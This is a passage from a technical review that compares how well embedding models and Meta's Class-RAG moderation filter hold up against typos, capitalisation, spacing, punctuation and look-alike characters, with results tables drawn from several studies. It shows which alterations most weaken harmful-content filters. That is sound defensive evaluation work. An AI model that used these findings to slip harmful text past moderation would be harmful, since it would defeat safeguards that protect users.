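Other experiments give a more favourable picture of these newer models. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, misspelled exactly one keyword in each search query, by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters. On MS MARCO, a set of web searches averaging six words, they measured how much of its nDCG@10 each model lost:

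| Embedding model | Kind | Loss from one misspelled keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Older BERT-style encoder | about 42% |
| BGE-M3 | BERT-style encoder | about 17% |
| Qwen3, Linq, GTE | Built on a language model, general-purpose | 6–12% |
| DIVER, ReasonEmbed | Built on a language model, specialised for reasoning | about 27% |

The general-purpose models do best, but a language-model base isn't enough to make a model robust, since DIVER and ReasonEmbed also have one and lost more than BGE-M3. On NQ, a set of longer questions, Contriever lost about 24% and the other models differed less. Size helped within the Qwen3 family, where the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost 17.4% on NQ and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 10.1%.

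It isn't clear why E5-Mistral did so badly in the Amazon study when Linq, which is also based on Mistral, did well here. Each query here had one realistic mistake, which is much milder than the random symbols scattered through sentences in the Amazon study and more like the errors in ordinary web text. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining on messy web text may protect the newer models, though their experiment can't confirm it.

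Replacing one word with a synonym lowered every model's score on MS MARCO by 22–27%, so a typo did less harm than a synonym to Qwen3, Linq and GTE. An earlier paper, *SenTest* (Chavan, Patankar and colleagues, 2023), found the opposite for two small encoders. Replacing a fifth of the words with synonyms did less damage to them than keyboard slips in a twentieth of the words. *SenTest* measured text classification rather than search, so the difference in encoders may not fully explain the reversal.

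Li and colleagues looked for properties that predict which models are least robust to typos. The best predictor was crowding, measured by the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen documents. Across seven models, its correlation with the loss from misspelling was 0.92 on NQ and 0.91 on MS MARCO, which fits the earlier point about closely packed embeddings. But retraining a small Qwen3 model to spread out its embeddings didn't make it consistently more robust, even though it cut the average similarity on one dataset from 0.80 to 0.14. Crowding therefore seems to predict the weakness without causing it. They also tested the spectral norm, a rough substitute for the Lipschitz constant, and found no significant correlation with the loss.

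Evidence on commercial models is harder to interpret. Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, tested five of them on long documents with random capitals, with every tenth character missing, or with digits in place of vowels, as in "H3ll0 w0rld". On a scale from 0 to 1, robustness ranged from 0.011 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to 0.319 for Google's gemini-embedding-001. These low scores don't isolate the effect of character changes. To score well, a model also had to rate a document's summary as more similar to the original than a copy with its words or sentences shuffled. A model largely insensitive to word order would fail that part even if it handled typos well. The scores also combine the three character edits, so they don't show the effect of each one.

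A more recent benchmark, *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026), tested 16 embedding models on paraphrases, translations and changes of style and length, but not on character-level edits.

### Case

*When Claims Evolve* (2025), a study of matching claims to fact-checks, found that changing the case of text clearly hurt the performance of encoders with case-sensitive tokenizers and hurt the others little or not at all, as expected from their tokenizers.

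The GDELT Project, which monitors news coverage, ran a small informal test of how case and spacing separately affect six models from around 2023. The table shows the cosine similarity between versions of its test sentence, "Monkeypox cases continue to climb".

| Model | Capital M against small m | "monkeypox" against "monkey pox" |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| USE Large | 1.00 | 0.71 |
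| USE Multilingual | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| USE Multilingual Large | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LaBSE | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Google's Gecko | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The capital letter did not change the embeddings from two of the models, but the space changed those two models' embeddings the most. In the previous section's worked example, the nearest label was guaranteed to stay the same only if the cosine was above about 0.989. One capital letter lowered the cosine below that for four of the six models, and one space did so for all six (the 0.99 in the table is 0.987 before rounding). A filter might still decide correctly in all these cases. The test used a single short sentence, and all six models are old.

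Newer work mostly treats case changes as a minor problem. According to *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026), a case change usually leaves a word as one token and the sentence's embedding close to the original, while many other character edits push the embedding well outside the region around the clean sentence. This is a better description of a single capital letter than of "hElLo WoRlD", which a case-sensitive tokenizer is likely to split into several tokens.

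*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports that converting requests to lower case reduced accuracy by exactly 0.0 points for each of 28 language models. This result probably means less than it seems to, because a loss of exactly zero in every model suggests that the test sentences were already in lower case. The models also answered prompts and were not encoders. The same experiment found large differences in resistance to typos. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean text but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness.

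### Spacing

Even a space at the start or end of a text can change the embeddings some current models produce. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, embedded single words with and without a space before or after them, then compared the similarities between words with human ratings. The space made no difference for MPNet and BGE, whose tokenizers discard it, and almost none for Cohere's model. It changed the results for the OpenAI, Voyage and Qwen models, whose tokenizers keep it. On one word list, a leading space lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.72 to 0.55 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, but raised it from 0.36 to 0.54 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

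Isolated words are an extreme case, because encoders learn mostly from longer texts. A stray space before a full sentence probably matters much less. But for a filter whose library contains single words or short phrases, Ranjan's results are a reason to trim spaces from both the library and the input.

Spaces inside words are a more serious problem, as "monkey pox" showed, but researchers have barely measured their effect on current embedding models. The nearest evidence comes from language models that generate text. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) inserted spaces inside words at eleven rates, from none to a space between every pair of letters, and asked models to align two versions of a document. Moderate splitting, as in "He llo wor ld", hurt performance more than complete separation, as in "H e l l o". The paper proposes that models process nearly normal text word by word and fully separated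 text letter by letter, but handle text between these extremes badly. If encoders behave the same way, testing a filter only on fully spaced-out text would underestimate the problem.

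## Experiments on matching altered text to a library of known items

Claim matching is much closer to what a filter does than similarity ratings or web searches are. Fact-checking organisations keep a library of claims they have already investigated. When a new post arrives, they embed it and look for its nearest neighbours in the library, to avoid investigating the same claim twice. An embedding-based filter does the same with a library of harmful texts. In *When Claims Evolve*, the source of the earlier finding about case-sensitive tokenizers, Jabez Magomere and colleagues tested how well this matching works after the post has been edited.

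### The fact-checking experiment

Magomere and colleagues used English tweets from two datasets. CheckThat22 has a library of 14,231 short verified claims and a test set of 202 tweets. FactCheckTweet has a library of 59,951 full articles, which the researchers split into paragraphs before embedding, and a test set of 537 tweets. They altered only the tweets, in six ways: case changes, typos, negation, replaced names, rewriting by a language model, and rewriting in four dialects such as Singlish. They applied every kind except dialect at both low and high strength.

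Software made the case changes, restoring normal capitalisation at low strength and putting the whole tweet in capitals at high strength. GPT-4o made all the other edits. It wrote five altered versions of each tweet and then, given a second prompt, discarded any that changed the claim, no longer fitted the fact-check or didn't read like a social media post. For typos, the remaining version with the smallest edit distance from the original became the light edit, and the one with the largest became the heavy edit.

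Three of the researchers checked 60 edits by hand, half of which GPT-4o had approved, and agreed with every approval. The rejections were less reliable, since the reported recall implies that nine of the ten rejected typo edits were also acceptable.

The "typos" category includes slang and abbreviations, and some of its edits are more extensive than ordinary typos. One of the study's examples reads "onli as dedli as the siznl flu". On CheckThat22, the light edits changed about 48% of a tweet's tokens and the heavy edits 68%. Both are far more than the single misspelled keyword in the search experiments described above.

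The score is MAP@20, mean average precision over the first 20 results. The table gives the change in points out of 100 between the original and altered tweets, with CheckThat22 first and FactCheckTweet second.

| Model | Full capitals | Light typos | Heavy typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-distilroberta-v1 | −35.4 / −23.9 | −15.8 / −7.9 | −13.9 / −13.4 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0 / 0 | −8.2 / −13.6 | −13.6 / −17.6 |
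| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0 / 0 | −8.3 / −9.2 | −8.4 / −11.2 |
| sentence-t5-base | −15.8 / −8.7 | −2.9 / −6.8 | −7.1 / −8.3 |
| sentence-t5-large | −9.9 / −6.2 | −2.1 / −6.3 | −5.4 / −7.6 |
| instructor-base | −9.4 / −8.3 | −4.4 / −4.7 | −3.2 / −8.3 |
| instructor-large | −4.5 / −3.4 | −1.1 / −4.6 | −1.7 / −5.7 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | −0.6 / −0.4 | −0.7 / +0.3 | −0.5 / −4.2 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | −0.6 / −1.1 | +0.7 / −1.4 | 0 / −3.0 |
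| BM25 (word matching) | 0 / 0 | −15.2 / −9.2 | −15.0 / −11.9 |

### Capital letters

The zeros in the first column follow from lowercasing. *all-MiniLM-L12-v2*, a documentation page from the vector-database company Pinecone, lists an "uncased" MiniLM as the model's base, and Microsoft, which released that base model, also describes it as uncased. The tokenizer of all-mpnet-base-v2 lowercases its input as well. Capitals therefore never reach either model, and identical embeddings would produce the change of exactly zero seen across 739 tweets.

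At the other extreme, all-distilroberta-v1 descends from a case-sensitive model. Hugging Face's *DistilRoBERTa base model* states that "english" and "English" are different inputs to that model. The T5-based models (the two sentence-t5 and two instructor models) also have case-sensitive tokenizers, and all four lost points.

A case-sensitive tokenizer doesn't always cause a large loss, though. SFR-Embedding-Mistral and NV-Embed-v2 both start from Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their scores changed, so the capitals did reach the encoder, but the change was at most 1.1 points. Training matters among smaller models too, since instructor-large lost less than half as much on CheckThat22 as sentence-t5-large, which has the same number of parameters.

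Restoring normal capitals never reduced any model's performance by more than 2.5 points, so the problem is text written entirely in capitals, which is common online. Magomere and colleagues suggest normalising case or choosing a case-insensitive model. An operator who normalises case for a case-sensitive encoder should lowercase the library as well as the incoming text, so that both have the same form.

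### Typos

No tokenizer setting removes typos, and typos lowered the scores of all the smaller encoders. The three BERT-style models at the top of the table lost about 8 to 18 points, and the T5-based models lost about 1 to 8. The two Mistral-based models stayed within a point of their clean scores on CheckThat22 but lost 3.0 and 4.2 points on FactCheckTweet with heavy typos.

Small differences in the table mean little. On CheckThat22, a single tweet whose correct match falls from first place to outside the top 20 lowers the score by about half a point. That may be why all-distilroberta-v1 appears to have done slightly worse with light typos than with heavy ones.

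BM25 is a standard word-matching formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It lost about 15 points on CheckThat22, because a misspelled word matches nothing in the library. Most of the encoders lost less. But on FactCheckTweet, all-MiniLM-L12-v2 lost more than BM25, so replacing word matching with embeddings doesn't guarantee better resistance to misspelling.

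When GPT-4o reworded the CheckThat22 tweets, none of the models lost more than two points and several gained, perhaps because the rewrites read more like the fact-checks. Results on FactCheckTweet were mixed, and all-mpnet-base-v2 lost 6 to 9 points. At least for short library items, the encoders were better at matching reworded claims, which is what operators use them for, than claims with altered spelling.

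Magomere and colleagues suggest that the Mistral-based models were robust because of their size and because developers now train language models on a lot of social media text. They found no significant correlation between the length of a model's embedding and its losses, which gives the size explanation little support. The training explanation is close to the one Li and colleagues proposed for their search results. It fits these edits because GPT-4o imitated the misspellings people write, and the web text used to train a model probably includes "dedli" or something like it.

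### What a reranker can repair

In many search systems, an encoder quickly picks a shortlist, then a slower model called a reranker processes the query together with each candidate and reorders the shortlist. Reranking seems a natural remedy for typos because the reranker works from the actual text and doesn't depend on one vector.

But the reranker can only reorder what the encoder found. Magomere and colleagues gave it the first 50 results. If a typo pushes the right fact-check down to 51st place, the reranker never sees it and the average precision for that tweet is zero. When each query has one correct item, this sets a ceiling:

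$$\text{MAP after reranking}\ \le\ \text{share of queries whose correct item is in the first 50}.$$

The next table shows the loss on CheckThat22 before and after reranking. The researchers measured each loss by comparing altered tweets with clean tweets that had gone through the same stages.

| Model and alteration | Loss without reranker | Loss with reranker |
|---|---|---|
| all-distilroberta-v1, full capitals | 35.4 | 25.5 |
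| sentence-t5-base, full capitals | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| BM25, heavy typos | 15.0 | 5.9 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2, heavy typos | 13.6 | 7.6 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2, light typos | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, heavy typos | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| NV-Embed-v2, light typos | none (gain of 0.7) | 2.6 |

Reranking raised the score of all-distilroberta-v1 on capitalised tweets by 30.4 points, nearly the size of the original loss, but it also raised the score on clean tweets by about 20, so most of the gap between the two remained. BM25 recovered more, presumably because the right item had usually moved down the shortlist but stayed on it.

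The last row shows that the reranker itself has trouble with misspelled text. NV-Embed-v2 alone lost nothing to light typos, so the 2.6-point loss after reranking must come from the reranker. Reranking also made this encoder's absolute results worse on the short CheckThat22 claims.

A filter that passes the nearest neighbours to a language model for the final decision has the same two-stage structure. However, the language model also judges the text itself, while a reranker can only choose from the list. A filter that decides by threshold or vote has no second stage to correct the encoder's mistakes.

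### Retraining the encoder and rewriting the text

Magomere and colleagues then tried two kinds of training and one kind of preprocessing to improve all-mpnet-base-v2, a small and widely used encoder, without a reranker.

Fine-tuning used 1,195 tweets paired with their fact-checks. It moved each tweet's embedding closer to that of its paired fact-check and farther from those of wrong fact-checks, including ones that BM25 had ranked highly.

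**Distillation** used pairs of texts that make the same claim, and needed no fact-checks. A frozen copy of the encoder, the teacher $M$, embeds one text $s$ of the pair. A second copy, the student $\hat M$, learns to give both $s$ and its variant $t$ the embedding that the teacher gives to $s$, by minimising the average over a batch of

$$\lVert M(s)-\hat M(s)\rVert^2+\lVert M(s)-\hat M(t)\rVert^2 .$$

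The first term keeps the student close to the original encoder. The second reduces the distance between a text's embedding and that of its altered version, which is the distance the margin condition limits.

**Claim normalisation** leaves the encoder unchanged. GPT-4o rewrites each incoming tweet in standard English, and the encoder embeds the rewrite.

The table gives MAP@20 out of 100. The last column is for 721 messages from tip lines on WhatsApp and other platforms, where the public sends claims to fact-checkers. Those messages average 150 words and cover topics and a period that the training tweets don't.

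| Method | Clean tweets | Tweets with typos | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 76 | 68 | 52.5 |
| Distillation | 83 | 73 | 53.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 90 | 77 | 59.8 |
| Distillation and fine-tuning | 89 | 78 | 59.9 |
| Normalisation | 77 | 78 | 58.0 |
| Fine-tuning and normalisation | 89 | 89 | 62.1 |
| NV-Embed-v2, no change | 98 | 98 | 64.0 |

Both kinds of training improved scores on misspelled tweets, but they improved scores on clean tweets more. The gap was 8 points before training, 10 after distillation and 13 after fine-tuning. Training made the encoder better at matching claims in general, but no less sensitive to typos. Only normalisation closed the gap, and combining it with fine-tuning added 21 points on misspelled tweets.

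Distillation worked much better for dialect, where it cut the gap for Nigerian Pidgin from 9 points to 1. It may have failed on typos because of the choice of pairs. The researchers started with 11,593 pairs of a clean and an altered claim, then expanded the set to 70,954 by pairing altered versions with each other. As a result, the teacher's text was itself altered in most pairs, and the student sometimes learned to copy the embedding of a misspelled claim. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

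On the new source, the best combination gained almost 10 points, and normalisation alone gained more than half of that. These messages had no added typos, so the column measures matching on unfamiliar text, not resistance to misspelling. Even the best version of the small encoder scored lower than an unmodified NV-Embed-v2.

Each option has drawbacks. NV-Embed-v2 has about 64 times as many parameters as all-mpnet-base-v2, and its embeddings have 4,096 numbers instead of 768, so the library takes over five times the storage. Retraining an encoder means embedding the whole library again. Normalisation adds a call to a large language model for every message, and GPT-4o refused to rewrite two claims that contained sensitive political or religious statements. Refusals could be a bigger problem in moderation, because a language model is most likely to decline the messages that matter most. An operator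 could send refused messages to human review.

### Search queries with typos

An earlier study, *Revisiting Query Variation Robustness of Transformer Models* (Hagen, Scells and Potthast, 2024), tested whether larger encoders still have this problem. It took 43 web searches from the TREC DL'19 dataset and 200 questions from the ANTIQUE dataset, and made one of three typos in each: two neighbouring letters swapped, a letter replaced at random, or a letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. BM25 picked 1,000 candidate passages using the clean query, and the encoder ranked them using the misspelled one, so the results reflect only the encoder's mistakes. The table averages nDCG@10 over the three kinds of typo.

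| Encoder | Web searches: clean → typo | Loss | Questions: clean → typo | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.70 → 0.56 | 20% | 0.25 → 0.19 | 23% |
| AnglE | 0.70 → 0.56 | 20% | 0.36 → 0.30 | 16% |
| OpenAI's Ada v2 | 0.69 → 0.59 | 14% | 0.37 → 0.31 | 16% |
| E5-Mistral | 0.69 → 0.63 | 9% | 0.41 → 0.37 | 9% |
| CharacterBERT | 0.64 → 0.58 | 9% | 0.29 → 0.26 | 10% |

CharacterBERT builds its word vectors from letters, and its developers trained it on misspelled queries. Typos lowered its score by about the same small percentage as they lowered the score of E5-Mistral, which is nearly 70 times larger. E5-Mistral ranked passages better both with and without typos. CharacterBERT's robustness didn't extend to other changes, such as a different word order, where it did slightly worse than SBERT. The comparison can't separate the effect of letter-based vectors from that of training on typos.

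Hagen and colleagues also tested two rerankers, using the misspelled query for both BM25 retrieval and reranking. BM25's failures carried through to the final ranking, especially on the web searches. The same problem limited the results of the fact-checking experiment.

They tried to make the models handle misspellings better by training CharacterBERT further on about two million altered queries, and by tuning the instruction that E5-Mistral receives with each query on about one million. This moved the embeddings of clean and altered queries closer together but barely changed the rankings for misspelled queries. Telling E5-Mistral in plain words to fix typos didn't help either. A defence that brings embeddings closer together may therefore fail to improve matching, so an operator should test the filter's decisions directly.

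Newer encoders haven't eliminated the loss. The best models in Li and colleagues' 2026 search experiments lost about as large a share as E5-Mistral did here, although the two studies used different query sets, so the comparison is rough. Li and colleagues also note that changing one word does more harm in a short query than in a long one, where other words carry some of the same information. The CheckThat22 tweets averaged 42 words, which may partly explain why NV-Embed-v2 lost so little on them. Chat messages and short image requests give a filter less surrounding text to use.

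### From a lower rank to a missed block

The findings on letter case are the most likely to apply to harmful-content filters, because a lowercasing tokenizer works the same way whatever the library contains. The typo figures are less certain to apply.

A filter only has to retrieve an item with the right label, not the particular item a fact-checker needs, so MAP@20 overstates the damage when a typo swaps one harmful neighbour for another. Because it measures only ranking, it can also miss a fall in similarity below the filter's threshold. Every test tweet had a matching fact-check, so the experiment had no equivalent of harmless messages and cannot estimate false alarms.

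The edits were also natural, because GPT-4o discarded any text that didn't look like an ordinary post. This rules out most split words, inserted punctuation and look-alike characters. The losses therefore estimate what happens when people rephrase and misspell posts as they pass them on, not when someone searches for alterations that defeat the matching.

Thresholds raise a further difficulty, because encoders use the cosine scale differently. Hagen and colleagues measured the average cosine $\mu$ between two randomly chosen queries. On the web searches it was 0.04 for SBERT, 0.65 for Ada v2 and 0.73 for CharacterBERT. A cosine of 0.73 is thus a strong match for SBERT and no match at all for CharacterBERT. To compare models, they rescaled the cosine $s$ so that unrelated texts score 0 on average and identical ones score 1:

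$$s_{\text{adj}}=\frac{s-\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

Suppose a misspelled text has a cosine of 0.90 to the original. On a scale where unrelated texts average 0 and identical texts score 1, the adjusted value is still 0.90 for SBERT but 0.63 for CharacterBERT. For CharacterBERT, the typo has moved the text over a third of the way from identical to unrelated. An operator therefore can't copy a threshold from one encoder to another, or keep it after retraining. Tuning only E5-Mistral's instruction lowered its average cosine between random queries from 0.56 to 0.24.

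## Meta's test of a retrieval-based moderator on obfuscated image prompts

The search and fact-checking experiments measured how well an encoder finds a particular stored text. In 2024, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested a whole filter, Class-RAG, on requests to image generators altered in the eight ways listed earlier. The models are old by 2026 standards, but Chen and colleagues reported results for each alteration separately and also tested a language model of the same kind without retrieval, so readers can estimate how much the embeddings contribute.

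### How Class-RAG reaches a decision

Class-RAG keeps a library of prompts labelled safe or unsafe. Each has an embedding and a short explanation of its label, written by a larger language model, Llama-3-70B. When a new prompt $x$ arrives, an encoder called DRAGON RoBERTa, which its developers trained for search, computes its embedding. The system then finds the two safe examples $S_2(x)$ and the two unsafe examples $U_2(x)$ at the smallest Euclidean distance. A fine-tuned copy of Llama-3-8B receives the new prompt and the four examples with their labels and explanations, and answers "safe" or "unsafe". The filter's score is the probability of "unsafe":

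$$\text{score}(x)=P\bigl(\text{unsafe}\mid x,\,S_2(x),\,U_2(x)\bigr).$$

Since the model always gets two examples of each kind, it can't classify a prompt by counting labels as a voting filter does. It doesn't receive the distances either, so it has to compare the wording of the new prompt with that of the examples. Retrieval has no minimum similarity, so even a garbled prompt unlike anything in the library comes with four examples.

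Chen and colleagues print one such case, a harmless caption about a clock tower, with stray spaces inside its words. The system retrieved two prompts about old men, one about a dancer and one about a giggling child. It is unclear from a single case whether the encoder failed because of the spaces or the library had nothing closer. The explanation stored with one of the four prompts was apparently an error message from the software that should have written it.

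To train the model, the researchers retrieved examples for each of 61,128 prompts and had Llama-3-70B write a justification that cited them. They put the justification after the answer so the finished filter can give its answer in one token and stop. Fine-tuning took less than 3.5 GPU-hours.

The researchers compared Class-RAG with two other classifiers. The first, called "Llama alone" below, was again Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned with a list of harm categories and no examples. The second was WPIE (Whole Post Integrity Embedding), a much smaller model that Meta had pre-trained on content moderation data. WPIE produces both a probability of harm and an embedding, so they also tried it as Class-RAG's encoder in place of DRAGON.

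### The test prompts

The training prompts and the main test set come from CoPro, which Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) built for *Latent Guard*, a prompt filter covered in a later section. They had a language model write unsafe prompts around 723 harmful concepts, then rewrite each prompt without the concept. For example, "a man gets murdered" could become "a man gets kissed". They reserved 145 of the concepts for testing, so CoPro can also test a filter on concepts it wasn't trained on.

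I2P++ combines the 4,703 prompts in I2P, an older collection, with captions of ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset. I2P's prompts came from Lexica, a website that shows AI-generated images with their prompts. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), which introduced I2P, found only a weak correlation between the toxicity of a prompt's wording and the inappropriateness of its images. The label "unsafe" therefore often reflects the image a prompt is likely to produce and can't be inferred from its wording.

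The harm is easier to see in the third set, which comes from *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023). Its harmful prompts came from Lexica, a template, and sentences on the message board 4chan that an automatic scorer rated as severely toxic. The harmless prompts were again COCO captions.

| Test set | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUPRC of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPro | Machine-written | Rewrites of the harmful ones | 0.50 |
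| I2P++ | Users' prompts from Lexica | Photo captions | about 0.16 |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 4chan, Lexica, template | Photo captions | about 0.65 |

Chen and colleagues don't report the random scores for I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion, but these can be calculated from the share of harmful prompts in each dataset. Their version of I2P++ has 29,717 prompts before they split it into validation and test portions. Of these, 4,703 come from I2P and the remaining 25,014 are captions, so the harmful share is $4{,}703/29{,}717\approx0.16$. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) counts 934 harmful prompts among the 1,434 in Unsafe Diffusion, a share of about 0.65. A score of 0.8 would therefore be very good on I2P++ but mediocre on Unsafe Diffusion.

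The researchers altered every prompt in a test set, harmless ones included, which makes the task easier than a live filter's, as explained earlier.

### Results on CoPro

The table gives AUPRC on CoPro for concepts that appeared in training. The averages include the unaltered prompts.

| Alteration | WPIE alone | Llama alone | Class-RAG with WPIE embeddings | Class-RAG with DRAGON embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
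| None | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Upper case | 0.889 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Inserted punctuation | 0.563 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Inserted spaces | 0.748 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Added text | 0.980 | 0.877 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
| Merged words | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.927 |
| Split words | 0.885 | 0.881 | 0.850 | 0.910 |
| Typos | 0.820 | 0.811 | 0.789 | 0.877 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.738 | 0.697 | 0.746 | 0.805 |
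| Average | 0.840 | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.938 |

Class-RAG with DRAGON has the best average score but does worst on look-alike characters. The small WPIE model beats it on added text and merged words.

Class-RAG and Llama alone both score a suspicious 1.000 on unaltered prompts, even for concepts missing from training, although CoPro's labels can be nearly arbitrary. One prompt labeled "unsafe" describes a surgeon's "steady hand" guiding a scalpel, while one labeled "safe" describes a surgeon's "confident hand" doing much the same. When Liu and colleagues simply asked a 7-billion-parameter language model which prompts were unsafe, it was right 75% of the time. The fine-tuned models have probably learned some difference in how the model that wrote CoPro's prompts phrases safe and unsafe ones.

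If so, part of each loss in the table may come from disturbing that trace rather than from hiding harmful words. This could help explain why adding a few characters in front of a prompt lowers Llama alone to 0.877, even though every original word stays intact, while punctuation inside the words hardly affects it.

Inserted spaces (0.999) did more damage to WPIE than split words (0.910), although the paper illustrates both with the same string, "Hello worl d". The software must have applied them differently, and the gap suggests that inserted spaces broke up the text more thoroughly. Language models might still cope better with inserted spaces, since *The Text Uncanny Valley* found that fully separated letters caused less trouble than partly split words.

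### How much of this is retrieval?

Chen and colleagues never report how often the encoder retrieves relevant examples, so its contribution has to be inferred. The clearest evidence comes from prompts obfuscated with punctuation. On these, WPIE's own classification score falls to 0.563, little better than chance, yet Class-RAG scores 1.000 using embeddings from the same network. That score can't be attributed to the encoder, because Llama alone scores 0.999 without any examples. WPIE may still have retrieved some relevant examples, but they weren't necessary for the high score.

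Subtracting the scores of Llama alone from those of Class-RAG with DRAGON gives a rough measure of what retrieval adds:

| Alteration | Concepts seen in training | Unseen concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | +0.108 | +0.071 |
| Typos | +0.066 | +0.014 |
| Added text | +0.043 | +0.003 |
| Split words | +0.029 | −0.020 |
| Merged words | +0.022 | −0.022 |

Retrieval helps most with look-alikes, where the language model alone performs worst. The other alterations leave no room for improvement. For unseen concepts, which have no examples in the library, retrieval raises the average only from 0.915 to 0.920. With WPIE's embeddings, retrieval lowers that average slightly, to 0.901. Chen and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, and that variation could account for differences of 0.02.

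Some of the apparent benefit of retrieval may instead come from written justifications. Class-RAG's model learned from these as well as from examples, while Llama on its own learned from neither.

On CoPro, the labels of a prompt's nearest neighbours are a poor guide to its own label. In a later experiment, Lu and colleagues let the nearest cases vote, using embeddings of the raw prompts from a much newer 8-billion-parameter encoder. Precision was only 61% for safe prompts and 71% for unsafe ones, even though the spelling had not been altered. An unsafe prompt and its safe rewrite share most of their words, so their embeddings tend to be close. A model that reads the text can tell them apart, which is presumably why Class-RAG does much better on CoPro than a vote would.

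### Prompts unlike the training data

I2P++ is a harder test of the encoder, because a model trained on CoPro can't recognise the harmful prompts by itself. The researchers tested Class-RAG with two libraries of examples and with no examples. The first library held 7,050 examples from CoPro, chosen by grouping similar prompts and keeping the most central one in each group. For the second, they added 1,691 examples from the validation portions of I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion, without retraining the model.

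| Alteration | WPIE alone | Llama alone | Class-RAG, no examples | Class-RAG, CoPro library | Class-RAG, enlarged library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.361 | 0.165 | 0.377 | 0.229 | 0.791 |
| Upper case | 0.247 | 0.098 | 0.360 | 0.311 | 0.843 |
| Added text | 0.307 | 0.170 | 0.369 | 0.270 | 0.816 |
| Merged words | 0.289 | 0.166 | 0.368 | 0.261 | 0.815 |
| Typos | 0.180 | 0.145 | 0.236 | 0.211 | 0.742 |
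| Split words | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.305 | 0.234 | 0.613 |
| Inserted spaces | 0.158 | 0.134 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.601 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.202 | 0.165 | 0.549 |
| Inserted punctuation | 0.171 | 0.114 | 0.227 | 0.183 | 0.318 |
| Average | 0.221 | 0.141 | 0.303 | 0.235 | 0.677 |

The paper's table gives the last average as 0.912. That must be a mistake, since the nine scores average 0.676 and the paper's text says 0.677. Someone may have copied the number from the CoPro average for Class-RAG with WPIE embeddings, which is also 0.912.

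Llama alone scores slightly below the 0.16 expected from a random ranking. Although it scored a perfect 1.000 on CoPro, it learned almost nothing that carries over to prompts written by people. Adding examples of the new kind raises Class-RAG's score on clean prompts from 0.229 to 0.791.

Compared with using no examples, the enlarged library adds 0.41 on clean prompts and 0.51 on prompts with typos, so the encoder evidently still finds useful neighbours for misspelled text. The gain is 0.31 to 0.35 for split words, inserted spaces and look-alikes, but only 0.09 for inserted punctuation. Inserted punctuation is thus the most damaging alteration on I2P++, where the language model depends on examples, although it did no damage on CoPro, where the model could manage without them. A likely reason is that punctuation makes the encoder retrieve the wrong examples, though the language model may also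 have trouble relating punctuated text to clean examples.

Upper case raises the score slightly, from 0.791 to 0.843. DRAGON RoBERTa has a case-sensitive tokenizer, like all-distilroberta-v1, which lost up to 35 points on capitalised tweets in the fact-checking experiment. Unlike a fact-checker, though, Class-RAG doesn't need to retrieve one particular text. Without examples, capitals lower the score a little, so the improvement must involve the retrieved examples, but Chen and colleagues don't explain it.

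The scores probably overstate how well the system detects harm. Every unsafe prompt in I2P++ is a request for an AI image, and every safe one is a photo caption. The added examples come from the same two sources, so they may mostly teach the model to tell image requests from captions. A real service receives only image requests, both harmful and harmless.

On Unsafe Diffusion, where the wording is more openly toxic, Class-RAG scored 0.917 on clean prompts with the CoPro library and 0.985 with the enlarged one. With the enlarged library, the alterations had little effect, and the lowest scores, 0.931 for punctuation and 0.953 for look-alikes, were well above the random level of 0.65. Llama alone was much less stable, and capitals lowered its score from 0.867 to 0.671, close to random. The worst alterations ranked in the same order on I2P++, so punctuation's effect there is less likely to be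 a quirk of that dataset.

### More examples

Chen and colleagues repeated the I2P++ test with smaller selections of the added examples:

| Added examples | Clean | Typos | Split words | Punctuation | Average of all nine versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 | 0.211 | 0.234 | 0.183 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.548 | 0.527 | 0.495 | 0.240 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.634 | 0.621 | 0.525 | 0.254 | 0.554 |
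| 850 | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.486 | 0.273 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.742 | 0.613 | 0.318 | 0.677 |

The first 212 examples account for 60% of the average gain. Chen and colleagues recommend enlarging the library to improve the filter, since storage costs much less than training. The results support this for ordinary text, but the gap between clean and obfuscated text widens as the library grows. Clean prompts score 0.05 higher than punctuated ones with no added examples, and 0.47 higher with all 1,691. The extra examples help an altered prompt only if its embedding stays near that of the clean one.

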